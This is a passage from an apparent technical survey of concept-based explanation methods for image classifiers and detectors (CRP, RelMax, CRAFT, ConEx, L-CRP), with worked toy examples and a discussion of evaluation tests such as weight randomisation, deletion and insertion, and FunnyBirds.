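Here $(u,v)$ are positions in the lower layer. Suppose "horse body" has an activation of 2, with 1.5 coming from the lower channel "legs" and 0.5 from the lower channel "mane". Its relevance of 4 would then divide into 3 for "legs" and 1 for "mane". Repeating this for several layers produces a concept composition graph, with wider lines for larger shares.

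Achtibat and colleagues draw one for a picture of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. They start from a channel in the classifier VGG-16 that they call "animal on branch", and show the two most relevant channels at each step down. Some of these concern the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and others the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). This graph applies to a single prediction, whereas earlier graphs of this type described a whole class or the network's weights, so they could not show that the same channel might respond to fur in one picture and a branch in another.

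The graph makes the name "animal on branch" more credible, because both parts of the name match something lower in the graph. But it shows only the top two lower channels, and the same people named those channels by looking at the same kind of reference images.

### Choosing reference images by relevance

CRP's ranking identifies concepts only by channel number, so a person needs reference images to learn what they stand for. The usual choice is the pictures that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximisation (RelMax), which chooses the pictures where channel $k$ receives the most relevance. As with activations, one can take the sum or the maximum over positions:

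$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{p,q} R_{(p,q,k)}(x\,|\,\theta), \qquad T_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_{p,q} R_{(p,q,k)}(x\,|\,\theta)$$

Since $\theta$ includes a class, the reference images can differ from class to class. For example, the "person" channel has a weight of 0 for "horse" and 1 for "cyclist". A picture of a horse with a rider activates it at 4, and a picture of a cyclist activates it at 2, so the horse picture ranks first by activation. The channel's relevance for each picture's own class is 0 for the horse picture and 2 for the cyclist picture, so the cyclist picture ranks first by relevance. Reference images chosen by relevance therefore show what the network uses the channel for.

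For a single class, the two rankings can still differ in earlier layers. Suppose a unit subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, sets negative results to zero and adds the rest to the class score. In one picture the channels have activations of 5 and 6, so the unit outputs 0 and neither channel gets any relevance. In another the activations are 3 and 1, so the unit outputs 2 and channel 1 gets a relevance of 3. Channel 1 is more active in the first picture but affects the score only in the second.

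Achtibat and colleagues compared the average activation and average relevance of the units in one ResNet channel and found a correlation of only 0.11. For a single strongly active unit, the correlation across pictures was 0.55. These figures cover one channel and one unit, so they show that activation and relevance can differ a lot, but not how often they do.

Choosing the class also helps interpret channels that have several uses. For example, one channel in VGG-16 responds to thin white strokes. The pictures in which it is most relevant show whiskers for the class "puma", strands of web for "spiderweb", and watermarks for several other classes.

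However, RelMax shows what a channel detects only if the channel supports the chosen class. "Brown patch" can never have a relevance above 0 for "horse", so RelMax for "horse" would rank pictures without a brown patch first. One would need to use a class such as "cow", which the channel supports, or look at the pictures where its relevance for "horse" is lowest.

Whole pictures often contain several things that could explain the relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues crop each reference image to the area that could have influenced the most active or relevant unit. They can then run LRP from the channel's own activation, blur the resulting map slightly and black out everything below a threshold, which is 40% of the map's highest value in one example. This makes it much easier to notice what a set of pictures has in common, such as orange and red parts, but the reader sees only the parts that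 LRP scored above the threshold.

With RelMax and masking, LRP determines how much a concept contributed to the prediction, where it appeared and which images represent it. If the propagation rule is unsuitable for a network, all three could be wrong and still agree with one another. Comparing the reference images with those chosen by activation is a useful check, because activations don't depend on the rule.

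### Channels that respond alike but count differently

Four channels in a version of VGG-16 show most clearly why relevance is worth measuring as well as activation. Achtibat and colleagues looked for groups of similar channels by measuring the cosine similarity of each pair's activation maps on both channels' reference images. These four formed a group that responded to keyboard keys, telephone buttons, dials and even roof shingles. A developer who wanted a simpler explanation might merge them into one concept, "button".

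The researchers then explained a picture of a remote control and a picture of a laptop. The channels' activation maps were partly alike on each picture. On one of the pictures, all four channels responded along the same diagonal. Their relevance was very different:

| Channel | Reference images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
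| 357 | Typical keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None or slightly negative | None or slightly negative |

So the network seems to use the shape of the buttons to tell the two classes apart. Channel 446 helps with neither class, but it is highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". If the four channels had been treated as one concept, their positive and negative relevance would have partly cancelled, and the explanation would have lost the distinction.

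Activation maps alone could not have revealed this. The comparison uses one picture per class, so it shows that similar channels can have opposite effects, but not how common this is. Switching off channel 357 in many laptop pictures and measuring the change in the score would test the interpretation without LRP.

### CRAFT: weakening concepts and watching the output

CRAFT, which factorises activations into amounts $U$ and directions $W$, uses separate methods for importance and location. To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1. They then rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network, $H$, to get the output:

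$$Y = H\big((U \odot M)\,W^\top\big)$$

Here $M$ holds the random multipliers, one per concept. Weakening an important concept should change the output a great deal, and weakening an unused one should change nothing. The total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis, puts a number on this:

$$S_i^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\text{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

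$M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all concepts except $i$. The numerator is the variance of the output when these multipliers are fixed and only concept $i$ changes, averaged over many settings of their values. The denominator is the total variance of the output.

If we use the invented network's four channels as the concepts, the output for "horse" is $4M_A + M_B - M_D$. All the multipliers have the same variance, so the variances are in proportion to the squares of 4, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 18:

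| Channel | Relevance (CRP) | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|
| A, "horse body" | 4 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| B, "vertical bar" | 1 | 1/18 = 0.06 |
| C, "person" | 0 | 0 |
| D, "brown patch" | −1 | 1/18 = 0.06 |

Both methods rank "horse body" first and give "person" a score of zero. But the Sobol index has no sign, so it rates "vertical bar" and "brown patch" the same, although one supports "horse" and the other counts against it. Squaring also makes small contributions look smaller. The bar contributed a quarter as much as the horse body, but its index is a sixteenth as large, so a developer looking for shortcuts might overlook the bar.

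The total index has the advantage of including interactions. In the photo with two source tags, occlusion gave each tag 0. If the score rises by the strength of whichever tag remains stronger after weakening, each tag gets a total index of 0.6. These add up to 1.2, more than the whole variance, because both include the effect of the tags' interaction.

Fel and colleagues use these indices to rank the concepts for a whole class. To compare this ranking with one based on TCAV scores, they added or removed concepts in order of importance, rebuilt the activations each time and recorded the class score. Over more than 100,000 images, the score changed faster with the Sobol ranking, and the result also held for other kinds of factorisation. This is good evidence that the Sobol ranking better predicts what happens when concepts are removed. But the test is less independent than it seems, because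 the Sobol index is itself calculated by weakening concepts, while TCAV only measures slopes.

The random multipliers also create combinations that may never occur, such as a horse's legs at full strength with almost no horse body. Because the network runs on rebuilt activations, the indices don't cover anything the factorisation left out.

### CRAFT: tracing a concept back to the picture

To find where a concept appears, Fel and colleagues need to know how the amount of that concept depends on the pixels. A gradient would measure this, but there is no simple formula to differentiate because a computer finds the amount by searching for the best fit.

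Because amounts can't be negative, the same change in an activation can change a concept's amount by more in one patch than in another. In the mixed channels P and Q, the direction for "horse body" is (1, 0) and the direction for "vertical bar" is (1, 1). For a patch with activations of (2, 1), the best fit is 1 unit of each concept, and raising Q by 0.1 raises the amount of bar by 0.1. For a patch with activations of (1, 1.2), a perfect fit would need −0.2 units of horse, which isn't allowed, so the best fit is 0 units of horse and 1.1 of bar. Raising Q by 0.1 then raises the amount of bar by only 0.05, whereas a formula that ignored the constraint would give 0.1 for both patches.

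Implicit differentiation gets the correct slope without retracing the computer's search. It starts from the conditions that any best fit has to satisfy, written as $F(s, a) = 0$, where $a$ is the list of activations and $s$ contains the amounts along with auxiliary variables that enforce the constraint. If the activations change slightly, the amounts must change in whatever way keeps the conditions true:

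$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Multiplying this by the slope of the activations with respect to the pixels gives the slope of the concept's amount with respect to the pixels. Any gradient-based heatmap method can then produce a concept attribution map by using the concept's amount in place of the class score. Occlusion and RISE also work, and they don't need the formula because they only require changing the picture and fitting the amounts again.

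A concept attribution map explains why the concept was present, whereas a CRP map explains how it affected the class score. CRAFT's map for "person" would highlight the rider even though the rider had no effect on "horse", so readers also need to consider the concept's importance. An importance score averaged over a class may not apply to the picture in question, because a concept that matters for most pictures of horses may have mattered little for this one.

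In one of the paper's examples, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT identifies "dirt" and "ski pants" as the two most influential concepts and locates them in the photograph. Many training pictures of shovels show dirt, and others show people in ski clothes clearing snow, so the network may have mistaken the spacesuit for ski pants. This explanation is convincing, and it could be tested by changing the trousers to see whether the label changes. However, the name "ski pants" is a human guess, and the concept could be padded or pale clothing in general.

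CRAFT assumes that the activations are non-negative, that the network works well on cropped images, and that there are enough images of the class for the factorisation. Fel and colleagues report that results varied little between runs, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees a unique factorisation.

### ConEx: presence multiplied by relevance

Like LAD, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from words, asking the language model GPT-4o for visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak". The segmentation model GroundedSAM then searches pictures for each attribute and outlines the examples it finds. For each concept, ConEx averages the classifier's activations over 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average over 100 segments showing other concepts. This gives a direction with one number, $v_h$, for each channel $h$.

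The next step computes two quantities at every position:

$$M_k = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max\big(0, \sum_h v_h f_h\big)}{n_k}\right), \qquad I_k = M_k \sum_h \max(0, v_h)\,R_h$$

The first, $M_k$, measures how strongly concept $k$ is present. It compares the activations $f_h$ with the concept's direction and divides the result by $n_k$, the highest value for the average example of the concept. The second, $I_k$, multiplies presence by the LRP relevance $R_h$ of the channels weighted most heavily in that direction. A position therefore has a high $I_k$ only if the concept is present there and the network used the channels associated with it.

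Finally, ConEx blanks out the areas where the concept is present and measures the relative drop in the probability of the class:

$$w_k = \frac{p - p_{\setminus k}}{p}$$

The overall heatmap is the sum of $w_k I_k$ over the concepts for the class.

Suppose the concepts for the invented network are "horse", "hurdle" and "rider", and that the example segments have the same activations as the three regions of the picture. The direction for "horse" is the activations of the horse region, (2, 0, 0, 1), minus the average of the other two regions, (0, 0.5, 2, 0), which gives (2, −0.5, −2, 1). The concept is fully present in the horse region, so $M$ is 1 and $I$ is 2 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 7. If "cyclist" is the only other class, both classes score 4 and "horse" has a probability of 50%. Blanking the horse region lowers this to about 5%, a relative drop of 0.91. The same steps for the other two concepts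 give:

| Region | LRP heatmap | $I_k$ | Drop $w_k$ | ConEx heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 | 7 | 0.91 | 6.3 |
| Hurdle | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Rider | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | 0 |

The regions are in the right order, and the rider correctly gets nothing. But the values no longer add up to the score of 4, and the horse counts about fourteen times as much as the hurdle instead of three times. ConEx can rank and locate concepts, but it doesn't divide up the score. It also mixes the evidence from "brown patch" into "horse", because both channels respond in the same place.

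The method assumes that the language model proposes the concepts the classifier uses, and that GroundedSAM outlines them correctly. It also filters the proposals. A concept must appear in at least 15% of the pictures of its class, and the outlined concepts must cover enough of the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that explanations based on such concepts can reduce the influence of spurious correlations. This is a weakness if the aim is to explain a classifier that relies on those correlations. If a classifier used hurdles to recognise horses, for example, the filter would probably remove the hurdle because it covers no part of a horse, and the explanation would not show that the classifier relies on it.

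### How well ConEx scores

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx mainly with insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals a picture's pixels in the order of the heatmap and measures how quickly the prediction recovers, so higher is better. Deletion removes them in that order, and lower is better. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, some of the results were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
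| RISE | 53.96 | 13.26 |
| Score-CAM | 56.92 | 11.97 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |

ConEx also came first on two other convolutional networks and on two collections of bird and dog pictures. Its lead over the second-best method, which comes from some of the same researchers, is consistent but small. Part of the lead may arise because ConEx weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when the concept is blanked out, which is close to what deletion measures.

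A test on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts, is more informative because removing a wing still leaves a normal-looking picture. ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness, which measures whether the parts a method rates highly are the ones that change the model's score when removed. The next best method scored 0.61. ConEx used the five known body parts as its concepts, so the test didn't measure its ability to find concepts.

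ConEx is built on LRP, and the paper states that ConEx improves on it, but none of the results tables lists LRP alone. The comparisons also omit CRP and CRAFT, leaving three other concept-based methods. When the researchers revealed whole concepts instead of pixels on the ResNet-50, ConEx scored 51.20, MCD 48.16, ACE 44.89 and ICE 43.74.

The full ConEx method had an insertion score of 59.21, and two further experiments each replaced one part of it. Replacing LRP with other heatmap methods gave scores between 56.99 and 58.96. Replacing the concept directions with ones built the way ACE, ICE or MCD builds them gave scores between 57.45 and 58.16. Because quite different sets of directions produced overall heatmaps of similar quality, a good insertion score for the combined map is weak evidence that the individual concepts are the ones the network uses.

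### Choices that change the explanation

CRP's results depend on the propagation rule, even when the network, picture and concepts stay the same. The z-plus rule, which hid the evidence against "horse" in the invented network, could also hide the button channels' evidence against a class. If every layer above them used z-plus, channel 357 could not receive negative relevance for "remote control", and the contrast between the two classes would be less clear. Achtibat and colleagues use different combinations of rules in different experiments, so a CRP result is incomplete unless it is reported with the rules used to produce it.

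The explanation also depends on the layer chosen. For simplicity, Achtibat and colleagues choose layers arbitrarily from the upper, middle and lower parts of their networks. An explanation at a late layer might attribute a prediction to "animal on branch", and one at an earlier layer to feathers and wood. Both can be correct, but their relevance totals can't be added together, because some of the relevance assigned to feathers first passed through "animal on branch" and would be counted twice.

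ConEx's insertion score depends on the thresholds for accepting concepts. When Elisha and colleagues raised both thresholds to 40%, the score fell to 57.41, probably because the filter removed useful concepts. Lower thresholds of 5% and 10% let in noisy concepts and gave a score of 56.81.

Whatever the settings, a person still has to interpret the reference images. Achtibat and colleagues call their channel names subjective, and Fel and colleagues say that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to define and may invite confirmation bias. ConEx supplies names in advance, but a person must judge whether the highlighted area fits the name. For the Northern Flicker, all the masked reference images for one channel are red, so "red spot" seems a natural name. Testing whether the channel responds to the colour, the shape or both would require pictures of red stripes, red backgrounds and spots in other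 colours.

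## Testing an explanation against the model

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. This is quick to check, and an explanation that fails is hardly worth testing further. The next step is to remove the pixels or concepts that rank highest in the explanation and see whether the model's score for its prediction falls. Since both tests can mislead, some researchers also use artificial pictures in which they can remove one cause at a time.

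### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and regenerated the heatmaps. In the main version of the test, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output down, until nothing the network had learned was left. A heatmap that looks the same after this can't help anyone find faults in the trained network.

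Suppose the invented network's weights for "horse" change from 2, 1, 0 and −1 to the random values −1, 0, 2 and 1. The four channels then contribute −2, 0, 8 and 1. The heatmap's values for the horse, hurdle and rider change from 3, 1 and 0 to −1, 0 and 8, and CRP's ranking also changes. The activation maps stay the same because the network computes them before it uses these weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of these labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about how pictures relate to labels, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If the heatmap for a medical scan stayed the same for a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, the heatmap could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

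Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. On the classifier Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the calculation kept the signs of the maps' values. The method multiplies gradients by pixel differences, so the shapes in the picture remain visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless, and anyone judging by eye would have missed the change.

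Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should change when the model does, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test but were clearly better at finding the patches whose removal lowered the prediction.

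One cause is noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For two unrelated maps the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and coloured the pixels at random would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Raw gradients are noisy, which helps them on this test.

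Another cause is that a partly randomised network still shares a lot with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the grass affect the prediction. In networks like ResNet, skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer unchanged. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. In the invented network, "person" has an activation of 4 and "vertical bar" has 1. If the new weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, "person" makes the larger contribution, positive or negative, in about 84% of draws. An accurate heatmap of the randomised network should therefore still look somewhat like the original heatmap.

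Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should give only a pass or a fail. Most of them helped develop LRP, which benefits from this conclusion, but the argument about noise holds regardless. That argument isn't a full defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even when every layer was random, so trained lower layers couldn't explain the resemblance.

The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, so its maps sometimes depend on the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how one draws the random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both original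 tests to detectors.

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the features that the lower layers respond to and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that such repairs are hard to define or would have to be specific to one architecture. The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and interprets this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because random noise would also have produced low similarity.

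### Removing what ranked highest

Deletion and insertion, which Elisha and colleagues used on ConEx, test the trained network itself. Deletion removes pixels or concepts in order of importance, and insertion restores them in that order. The area under the curve of scores summarises the result in one number.

Here is what happens to the score for "horse" when we delete the invented network's channels in two different orders:

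| Channels removed | Ranked by relevance | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 (A, "horse body") | 4 (C, "person") |
| 2 | −1 (B, "vertical bar") | 0 (A, "horse body") |
| 3 | −1 (C, "person") | −1 (B, "vertical bar") |
| 4 | 0 (D, "brown patch") | 0 (D, "brown patch") |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0 for relevance and 5 for activation, and lower is better. The activation ranking uses its first step on the rider, which doesn't help. With insertion, the relevance ranking takes the score from 0 to 4, 5, 5 and back to 4. The score rises above its final value because the evidence against "horse" is added last.

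An explanation can produce a steep deletion curve even if its concepts are wrong. In the version of the network with mixed channels, P contributes 6, so removing it lowers the score from 4 to −2, a steeper fall than from removing "horse body". The mixed channels therefore do better on the test, even though they misrepresent how bars affect the score.

In CRAFT's concept deletion and insertion tests, ranking concepts by Sobol index gave steeper curves than ranking them by TCAV score. Fel and colleagues attribute TCAV's weaker result to noisy gradients, and expect the noise to increase further from the output.

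The invented network, which has no noise, suggests an additional reason. TCAV ignores the size of an effect, so "horse body" and "vertical bar" tie with a TCAV score of 1. If the bar is removed first, the network's score falls only from 4 to 3. The Sobol index ranks "horse body" well ahead but ties "vertical bar" with "brown patch". Removing the brown patch second, after the horse body, would raise the network's score from 0 to 1. Signed relevance avoids both problems here, but the published comparison covers only Sobol and TCAV, so it doesn't show how well CRP's ranking would do on real networks.

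Insertion and deletion can also favour different methods. Akash and colleagues, who developed LAD, compared four concept methods on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scenes. They report deletion as the damage done, so higher is better in every column:

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
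| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD scores best on insertion and FACE scores best on deletion. On Places365, ICE beats CRAFT on insertion but does far worse on deletion. The rankings can differ because insertion measures whether the top concepts are enough for the prediction, while deletion measures whether they are necessary. For example, if a photo has two source tags, one may be enough for the prediction, and removing either one may not change it.

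Neither test checks whether a concept matches its name. Elisha and colleagues try to measure this with the cosine similarity between a concept's direction and the activations of new examples of the concept. On ResNet-50, the average was 0.68 for their method, ConEx, compared with 0.56 for MCD, 0.53 for ACE and 0.49 for ICE. The measure favours ConEx because ConEx builds its directions by averaging examples of the same kind.

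### What can mislead a deletion test

As with the grey square in occlusion, the score may fall partly because the altered input is unlike the images the network was trained on. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with a blurred copy of the same area, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. This changes the image less than a grey square does, but they acknowledge that the results depend on the replacement used.

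Switching off channels has the same problem. In the mixed network, P responds to everything that Q responds to, so no picture could produce a P of 0 and a Q of 1. Deleting P puts the network in that state, which is why the score falls so far.

Redundancy can hide a concept's importance, as it did when occlusion covered the two source tags one at a time. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that keeps the label when everything else is erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part would do. If either tag is enough for the label "horse" and nothing else in the photo supports it, each tag alone is an abductive explanation, and the only contrastive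 explanation is the pair.

Each extra concept doubles the number of possible sets, so Canizales and colleagues keep the search manageable by assuming that putting a concept back never changes the prediction away from the original label. They report evidence for this assumption, but the invented network can violate it. If a rival class always scores 3.5, the network predicts "horse" when only "horse body" is present, because "horse" scores 4. Putting "brown patch" back lowers the "horse" score to 3, so the network predicts the rival class. Canizales and colleagues also note that, in practice, erasing one concept can change the strength of others.

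In a non-linear network, a channel's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. The earlier unit, for example, subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 and sets negative results to zero. With activations of 3 and 1, channel 1 has a relevance of 3, but removing it lowers the output by only 2, from 2 to 0. The two differ because relevance divides up the output for the actual input, while removal compares that output with the output for a different input. A mismatch is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the relevance is wrong.

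The result also depends on whether one tracks the class score or the probability. If "horse" and "cyclist" are the only classes and both score 4, removing "person" leaves "horse" at 4 but lowers "cyclist" to 0, so the probability of "horse" rises from 50% to 98%. Binder and colleagues plotted probabilities, while Fel and colleagues used class scores, so their curves measure slightly different things.

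### Pictures whose causes are known

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs by generating the training pictures themselves. They rendered 50,500 pictures of birds from 50 invented species, keeping 500 for testing. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, and every species that fits the remaining parts counts as a correct label. Birds without tails are therefore familiar to the network, so the fall in the score when the tail is removed fairly measures how much the tail mattered.

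To score an explanation for correctness, Hesse and colleagues add up the importance it assigns to each part, for example by summing a heatmap over the wings. They then compare the ranking of the five parts with the ranking by actual effect:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the rank correlation, averaged over the test pictures. Correctness is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0.5 when they are unrelated. If we treat the three regions of the invented network's picture as parts, removing each in turn lowers the score by 3, 1 and 0. The heatmap has the same values, so its correctness is 1. The summed activations are 3, 1 and 4, which gives a correlation of −0.5 and a correctness of 0.25.

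Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, most of them heatmaps. Every method was weak on correctness. Many could identify the important areas but ranked them poorly. Among the methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Ignoring the signs of its scores made it slightly worse overall, mainly because it then distinguished less well between evidence for different classes. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their maps are too coarse to pick out a beak or an eye. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another, so a good result on VGG-16 may not hold on ResNet-50.

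ProtoPNet, the closest to a concept method in the study, is a network that classifies a picture by comparing patches of it with patches from the training pictures. This kind of explanation makes sense only if the matching patches show the same thing. Only 510 of 1,000 patches included a bird part that also appeared in the matching training patch. About 26% contained none of the bird parts counted in the test, and 18.5% contained four or five. These results are a reason not to trust a concept just because its example pictures look convincing. They provide little evidence about CRP or CRAFT, which explain an existing network and were not in the study.

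In 2026, Elisha and colleagues, from Tel Aviv University and the Open University, used the same benchmark to compare ConEx with heatmaps. Some of the correctness scores on ResNet-50 appear below, along with the rank correlation that each one implies:

| Method | Correctness | Implied rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Score-CAM | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 0.59 | 0.18 |
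| ConEx | 0.64 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best, but a correlation of 0.28 means it still often ranked the parts incorrectly, even though its concepts were the five true parts.

The benchmark removes one part at a time and so measures each part's effect separately, but a network may use parts in combination, recognising a species equally well from the beak and tail or from the wings and feet. Hesse and colleagues address this with a separate completeness test, which accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the species. The benchmark also can't test whether an explanation would reveal a background shortcut like the hurdle, because its backgrounds are random and don't predict the species.

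## Explaining one object in a crowded image

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, but many practical systems must handle several objects at once. An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and assigns a class to each box. A semantic segmenter assigns a class to every pixel, and the pixels labelled "horse" form the horse mask. Dreyer and colleagues, whose hurdle picture inspired the invented network, adapted CRP to both kinds of system as L-CRP (CRP for Localization Models) and compared it with heatmap methods and activations on four networks.

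### Why heatmaps and activations say less here

A segmenter mostly needs information from the bus itself to decide which pixels belong to it, so the heatmap for the bus tends to look like the mask, which the user already has. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, the LRP heatmap covered the whole bus. L-CRP split the same relevance into concepts, and the top two were the wheels and the yellow and black of a school bus. For a sheep, the heatmap marked the head and the middle of the body, while the top two concepts were bright fur and a face seen from the front with its ears sticking out. A heatmap that matches the mask still has some value because it suggests the network made little use of the surroundings.

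Activations have a different problem. Just as they don't change with the class one wants to explain, they don't change with the object. Suppose the invented network is now a detector, and a second horse stands in a fourth region of the picture. "Horse body" has an activation of 2 on the first horse and 3 on the second. Each box gets its own score, which we assume depends only on what is in the box or right beside it. The first horse's box still scores 4, and the second scores 2 × 3 = 6. The values for "horse body" are:

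| "Horse body" | First horse | Second horse |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 |
| Relevance for the first box | 4 | 0 |
| Relevance for the second box | 0 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM for the first box | 1 | 1.5 |

Grad-CAM makes the second horse brighter than the one it is meant to explain. The slope of the first box's score is 2 on the first horse and 0 in the other three regions, so Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the average, 0.5. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, attribute Grad-CAM's highlighting of every object of a class to this averaging. Their method keeps a separate slope for each position, smoothed slightly to reduce noise. Without the smoothing, it would give 4 on the first horse and 0 on the second, the same as the relevance.

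ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, takes about 3 minutes per picture with 5,000 masks. So a heatmap can be both fast and specific to one object, but it still adds up all the channels at each position.

### Starting from one box or one mask

L-CRP changes only the starting point of CRP. A detector produces a score $f_{(b,c)}(x)$ for every box $b$ and class $c$. To explain why box $k$ has class $y$, L-CRP sets the relevance at the output to

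$$R_{(b,c)} = \begin{cases} f_{(b,c)}(x) & \text{if } b = k \text{ and } c = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the first box starts with 4 and the second with 0. CRP then passes the relevance back as usual.

A detector also outputs four coordinates for each box. L-CRP assigns these no relevance at the start, so it explains why the detector called something a horse but not why it put the edges of the box where it did. Some heatmap methods, such as ODAM, can explain any single number that the detector outputs, including a coordinate. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) explains both the class and the box, using Shapley values and interactions between pixels to capture evidence that only counts in combination.

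For a segmenter, the relevance starts at all the pixels where the chosen class has the highest score:

$$R_{(p,q,c)} = \begin{cases} f_{(p,q,c)}(x) & \text{if } c = y \text{ and } y \text{ is the top class at } (p,q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three pixels have "horse" scores of 5, 2 and 1, but the third scores higher for "hurdle". Their relevance then starts at 5, 2 and 0. Dreyer and colleagues started every pixel in the mask at 1 in the first version of their paper, from 2022, which would give 1, 1 and 0. The published version gives more weight to pixels with high scores.

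A user can also restrict the start to part of the mask, such as the wheels of the bus. This matters in a crowded image because a semantic segmenter gives two horses standing side by side the same mask, so the user has to mark out the one to explain.

### Do the top concepts matter to the object?

Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP on two segmenters, UNet (trained on street scenes) and DeepLabV3+, and two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. They ran a deletion test on the channels for 100 random predictions per network, measuring the fall in the average score within the mask for segmenters and in the box's class score for detectors. The figures below come from the 2022 version and are averages over about 20 layers of each network. Higher is better, but only figures in the same column are comparable because the networks' scores are on different scales.

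| Channels ranked by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

The gamma rule scored 32% to 62% higher than maximum activation. This is expected in crowded images, where the most active channels may belong to another object.

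The experiment gives good evidence for ranking concepts by their effect on the chosen object, but not for any one way of calculating that effect. The plain gradient, a simpler method than LRP, outperformed all three LRP rules on DeepLabV3+, and also outperformed them on UNet in an insertion test. The published version has slightly different figures (4.51 for the gamma rule on UNet, for example) and adds Grad-CAM, which had the best result on DeepLabV3+ (3.79).

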